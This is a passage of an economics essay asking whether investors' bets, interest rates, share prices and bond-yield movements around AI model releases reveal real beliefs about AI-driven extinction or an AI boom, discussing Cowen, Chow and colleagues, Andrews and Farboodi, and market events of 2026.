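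Yglesias made money by following the advice of people worried about AI safety to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips. He passed up advice to get a job at the AI company Anthropic and be paid partly in stock, which he says would have been profitable too. Cowen would call these easy bets, along with the index-fund calls that others in the same circle recommend. That is fair for shares, but an out-of-the-money call expires worthless unless the market rises a great deal, so a buyer who is wrong about an AI boom loses the whole premium. By Cowen's reasoning, people who buy these calls reveal a real belief that AI will transform the economy, though the calls are not evidence either way about whether they also expect it to kill everyone.

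Yglesias admits it is "a little embarrassing" for people worried about safety that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism about AI. But he complains that optimists label everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why these people don't behave as if the world were doomed. This is a good objection to any test based on how believers live, because someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance should mostly plan for survival.

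*AI-Oriented Investments*, a LessWrong post, is a small counterexample to Cowen's complaint that these communities don't understand finance. Most of the holdings it lists are AI suppliers, such as the memory-chip maker Micron and the chip-equipment maker ASML. But its author has also shorted futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to hedge against risks such as tariffs, and shorted interest-rate futures to bet that AI will raise rates. Both shorts concern economic events rather than extinction.

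Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made much larger bets of the same sort through his hedge fund, Situational Awareness. The fund bought shares in companies that supply the AI boom, such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, and shorted software companies such as Adobe. According to Faber (2026), both kinds of trade lost money in July 2026. Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters that the fund's portfolio lost 67 percent of its value that month and that the fund sold most of its shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm. The fund was still up 80 percent for the year.

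Aschenbrenner's next steps show why the absence of a short can be misleading. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. Yet in a letter dated 24 November, he told investors that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive in 2028 and that most of today's companies would lose their value on the way. He expected Nvidia, gold and property to lose value as well. Someone who looked only for short sales would wrongly conclude that he had no such expectations, because he had stopped shorting after the fund nearly collapsed. His reason is a weak excuse for believers who don't buy puts, since a put buyer can lose only the premium.

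### Bets on the end of the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, bet directly on catastrophe in January 2017 against Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Because the pessimist gets the money first, he doesn't have to collect it after a catastrophe.

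Yudkowsky's probability is still hard to work out from the bet. If no catastrophe happens, the bet amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. If he discounts future money by 2 percent a year, the $200 is worth about $155 to him today, and he should accept only if he thinks the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is at least 35 percent. If he discounts it by 5 percent a year, the $200 is worth about $106, and a chance of about 6 percent is enough. Someone very frightened or only mildly worried could therefore make the same bet. With only $100 at stake, Yudkowsky could also have made it for fun or to make a point.

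Larger bets of this kind require the optimist to trust that the pessimist will repay. A pessimist who spends the money straight away may be unable to, so the optimist has good reason not to lend much. The pessimist could guarantee repayment by keeping enough in savings, but would then gain very little from the bet. Repaying out of later earnings would help, but it leaves the optimist relying on the pessimist's future income.

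Some believers would do better to bet on outcomes in which they expect to survive. For example, a believer might think a moratorium on new data centres is unlikely but would greatly improve humanity's chances. A bet that the moratorium will happen pays out when the believer is most likely to be alive to spend the money. The believer might therefore accept worse odds than other people would, and could seem more confident that the moratorium will happen than they are, like the husband in Aumann's example who bets on his wife's recovery.

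### Saving and retirement

How much believers save may also be a weak test of their forecasts. Unlike trading options, saving is a decision nearly everyone has to make, but even strong pessimism may change how much people save only a little. A 30 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe before retirement makes each dollar of pension savings worth about 30 percent less. This gives the person a reason to save somewhat less, but they still have a 70 percent chance of needing a pension.

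In a 2023 post of practical advice for people worried about AI, Mowshowitz told them to keep saving for retirement, mostly as they otherwise would, and not to run up large debts on the assumption that they would never have to repay them. He also said that having children was still a good idea. Someone who follows this advice will behave much like someone who never thinks about AI, so ordinary saving is weak evidence of private doubt. It would be stronger evidence of doubt in someone who says that catastrophe is nearly certain within a few years.

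Cowen has said little in public about his own money. In The Free Press he wrote that he was not giving investment advice, and he declined to estimate the chance that a major AI company would go bankrupt. He nearly agrees with Niederhoffer that investors should never go net short, which suggests that he isn't net short himself. That fits his view that AI won't end in catastrophe, but by his own reasoning, not being net short is an easy bet that reveals very little.

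## Do asset prices show that AI catastrophe is unlikely?

Cowen wrote in 2024 that market prices "basically offer zero support" for predictions of doom, and added that many of the people who make them are fans of prediction markets in other contexts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a certain event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders give the event about a 30 percent chance. Cowen's point is that people who respect such prices on other subjects should notice when prices in much larger markets show no sign that traders are alarmed about AI.

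People who fear AI catastrophe can fairly answer that election markets differ from stock markets. A trader who thinks an election contract is too cheap can buy it, wait for the election and collect, which is how better-informed traders correct the price. Nobody can collect on a contract that pays out after extinction. A share index isn't such a contract either, because its price also depends on profits, interest rates and much else.

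Cowen is right that buying puts doesn't require a strong version of the efficient market hypothesis. Inferring the size of the risk from today's prices requires more. Investors must have considered the danger, their opinions must affect prices, and prices must differ depending on whether the danger is high or low. If that last condition fails, prices would show no sign of catastrophe even if one were likely.

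The two claims also weaken each other. Puts are underpriced only if the market has underestimated the risk, and in that case its prices are poor evidence that the risk is low. Cowen can still tell believers that they should either accept the market's estimate or buy puts to profit from its error.

### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had already offered believers that choice in a January 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Cowen reprinted much of its summary that month in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), nearly two years before his own posts on shorting. The three economists argue that real interest rates, meaning interest rates minus expected inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to kill them soon or to make them very rich soon. People who expect to die soon have no reason to save, and those who expect to be very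 rich soon have little reason to, because an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be then. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to pay higher rates.

Economists call the underlying relation the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, it is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, and *ρ* is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future only because it is later. The yearly chance of extinction is *δ*, the expected yearly growth of consumption per person is *g*, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar falls in value as people get richer.

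Suppose *ρ* is 1 percent, *γ* is 1 and *g* is 2 percent. With no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 percent. With a 2 percent yearly risk, it is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 percent. A lender who would otherwise accept $103 next year in return for $100 today asks for about $105, because they have only a 98 percent chance of being alive to receive the money. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year with no risk of extinction, the rate would be 31 percent.

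Actual rates were far below that. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7 percent over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of minus 2.4 percent. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating it. They estimated that, in the second case, investors were forgoing at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. They thought the evidence was strongest against transformative AI within ten years, and they offered their argument as one model to weigh among several.

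The theory's claim about growth has decent support. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, although the periods overlap, so the data contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. A later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), added professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries and found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth.

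There is much less evidence about extinction. In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues said they found essentially no research on how existential risk affects real rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less. People who are convinced they may die early do seem to plan accordingly, but an investor thinking about AI has no equivalent of a genetic test result, only an argument that most other investors don't accept.

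### How much risk could interest rates hide?

The rule is better at detecting extreme beliefs than moderate ones. In the earlier example, one believer puts the chance of extinction over ten years at 5 percent and the other at 85 percent, or about 0.5 percent and 17 percent a year. If all investors agreed with the second, the real rate would be 20 percent or more, so investors as a group clearly don't. If they all agreed with the first, the rate would rise by only half a percentage point. The yield on a 30-year American inflation-linked bond rose by that much between February and August 2026 for unrelated reasons.

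Nobody knows the other terms well enough to calculate *δ* by subtracting them from the real rate. The illustrative numbers above give a real rate of 3 percent with ordinary growth and no risk from AI, but the actual rate at the end of 2022 was about half that.

Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, because people save more when they are less sure of the future. Chow and colleagues include a version of the rule that subtracts half of *γ*² times the variance of growth. If *γ* is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, the correction is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, which cancels the effect of a 2 percent yearly extinction risk. A standard deviation of 20 points is very large by historical standards, but it isn't absurd for someone who thinks AI may bring either explosive growth or economic ruin.

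Disasters that leave survivors have a similar effect. People who fear a terrible depression want savings to live on, so economists generally expect this kind of risk to lower real rates. This complicates Cowen's argument, because he thinks most bad AI scenarios pass through partial catastrophes first. Investors who agreed with him about this might buy government bonds for safety, and real rates would fall as their fear grew.

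Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes a separate objection about the boom, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, and if AI keeps inventing things people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable to them however rich they become. Chow and colleagues accept that real rates might then not rise before a boom, but rates would still rise with the risk of extinction.

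### Whose beliefs do prices contain?

An asset price is very roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose the owners of 1 percent of all wealth put the chance of extinction at 5 percent a year and everyone else puts it at zero. The weighted average is 0.05 percent a year, which is far too small to detect in interest rates.

A well-informed minority can often move a price much further than this by betting heavily, but here, as with puts, the bet has to pay off while there is still time to spend the money. Someone who shorts a 30-year inflation-linked bond has to pay the bond's interest to its lender every year while waiting. The few traders who hold this view also have limited capital, and the Treasury market is worth tens of trillions of dollars. If they did push bond prices down, other investors would think the bonds were cheap and buy them.

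The missing $1 trillion is therefore a good reason to doubt that markets have overlooked a coming boom, because people who bet on the boom would be alive to collect. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that markets have overlooked an extinction. Prices are close to an opinion poll on extinction among wealthy people, most of whom have not studied the question. Such a poll is some evidence, but it adds little to Cowen's observation that most well-informed people have heard the believers' arguments and remain unconvinced.

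### Share prices and a dangerous boom

Share prices are harder still to read. A simple formula for the price of a share is

*P* = *D* / (*r* + *δ* − *g*)

where *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is now the return investors would demand if there were no risk of extinction, *δ* is again the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is the yearly growth of the dividend. If *D* is $1, *r* is 6 percent, *g* is 4 percent and there is no risk of extinction, the share is worth 1 / 0.02 = $50. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction cuts it to 1 / 0.03, or about $33. If investors also expect dividends to grow by 5 percent a year instead of 4, the price goes back to $50.

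Someone who sees a share price of $50 can't tell whether investors expect a safe world with 4 percent growth or a dangerous one with 5 percent growth. High share prices are therefore compatible with the view, held by many people who fear AI catastrophe, that AI is dangerous but lucrative.

The example keeps *r* fixed, which is reasonable if AI companies are taking a larger share of an economy that grows at its usual rate. If the whole economy grows faster, the Ramsey rule implies that *r* rises too. With *γ* equal to 1, it rises by one percentage point, and the share price stays at $33. For this reason, Chow and colleagues consider the effect of even a safe AI boom on share prices ambiguous. They prefer to look at interest rates, which both a boom and a risk of extinction would raise. Low rates are therefore evidence against both, but we couldn't tell from high rates alone which of the two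 investors expect.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Another approach is to watch how prices change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied American government bond yields, the returns buyers get if they hold the bonds until repayment. The first version covered releases of AI models in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

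Long-term yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell around these release dates. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after the release. It began 10 to 15 trading days beforehand, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that random dates would produce a movement that large about 4 percent of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent, which is too high to rule out chance.

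They then sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group, where it passed the random-date test in both windows. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no clear pattern.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which introduced the paper's first version, answered its title question "No". That answer follows from the standard theory, under which expecting either a boom or extinction should raise yields. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may take transformative AI seriously, since news about it moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to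 AI.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release lowers expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowers the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because they set *γ* at 2. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to about 2.9 points. Investors would have to have put the chance of an extreme outcome at about 3 percent a year when ChatGPT appeared, and then come to think it less likely as the models improved. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also find the sizes surprising and look for other explanations.

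They also tested whether changing fears of extinction could fully explain the movements in bond prices. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone should leave the ratio of their prices the same. The ratio changed for long-dated bonds, so something else must have affected their prices.

AI might make shareholders richer and leave people who rely on safe bonds worse off. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result, with interest rates rising as households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives. The direction of the effect evidently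 depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss two more explanations. The first is that AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people, who save more of their income and so bid up bond prices. The second is that faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, as Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. The price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

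The results also depend on which releases a study includes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fall after releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and rise after releases of open-weight models.

Under the standard theory, yields should have risen around the releases if each advance in AI had made investors more afraid of extinction. They fell, but this is only mild evidence for Cowen, because many other things can move yields by a tenth of a point and because yields generally rose over the same three years. The 30-year real yield went from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to a monthly average of 2.58 percent in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

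### What moved markets in 2026?

Real yields kept climbing in 2026. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that a 30-year inflation-linked bond sold at a real yield of 2.473 percent in February and 2.973 percent on 20 August. That half-point rise lowered the bond's price by about a tenth, before the adjustment for inflation. The 10-year real yield, which had also ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, was 2.91 percent on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, gave a figure of 2.95 percent four days later.

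In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues fitted a line to past data to forecast growth from real interest rates, but warned readers not to take it too seriously. With a 10-year real rate of 1.6 percent, the forecast was 2.6 percent yearly growth. With today's rate, it is about 4 percent. The essay also suggested that anyone who thought markets were underestimating AI could bet on rising real rates. People who did so in January 2023 and kept the bet will have made money.

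But they may have been right for reasons that have little to do with the theory. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026), a Reuters analysis from August, attributes the rise largely to borrowing. Large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds so far that year to pay for AI, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and the US government was running a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP. Investors expected central banks to raise rates, and growth was fairly strong. Tipswatch also cites inflation caused by the war in Iran. AI was therefore pushing up real rates, but mainly because companies expected to profit from it and borrowed to build data centres. None of the investors and analysts Robertson quotes mentions extinction.

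Events in September came closer to a direct test. Economics blogger Noah Smith wrote on the 18th that AI risk had "exploded onto the national scene". His *Roundup #88* (Smith 2026) cites a Politico poll in which majorities across party lines worried about existential risk from AI. He lists investors among the main opponents of slowing AI down, because they thought a slowdown would hurt profits. The Nasdaq Composite still reached its peak on 6 October, by Kotlikoff's account, so within three weeks it had recovered from any fall in response to the warnings.

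Perhaps most of the worried public thought the chance of extinction was small. If so, their worry would have had little effect on share prices, and Cowen's reading of those prices is sound. But people may also worry without changing their investments, just as Vanguard's clients often left theirs alone when their forecasts changed. Or investors may have expected AI profits to make up for the danger. In either case, prices would have stayed high even if many people thought the risk was serious.

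AI shares fell later in October, and investors had financial reasons for selling. Google's shares lost 13 percent in two days after the company reported that it had spent another $51 billion on AI in three months and planned to spend more, Kotlikoff writes. On 30 October, the sell-off in technology shares wiped out more than $1 trillion. Investors who bought puts were worried about borrowing costs and wanted to protect large gains, according to The Jerusalem Post. The cost of insuring the debt of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle against default reached its highest level since 2021. Someone who feared AI catastrophe and owned puts on these companies might have made money that month, but mostly because other investors had begun to doubt that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it.
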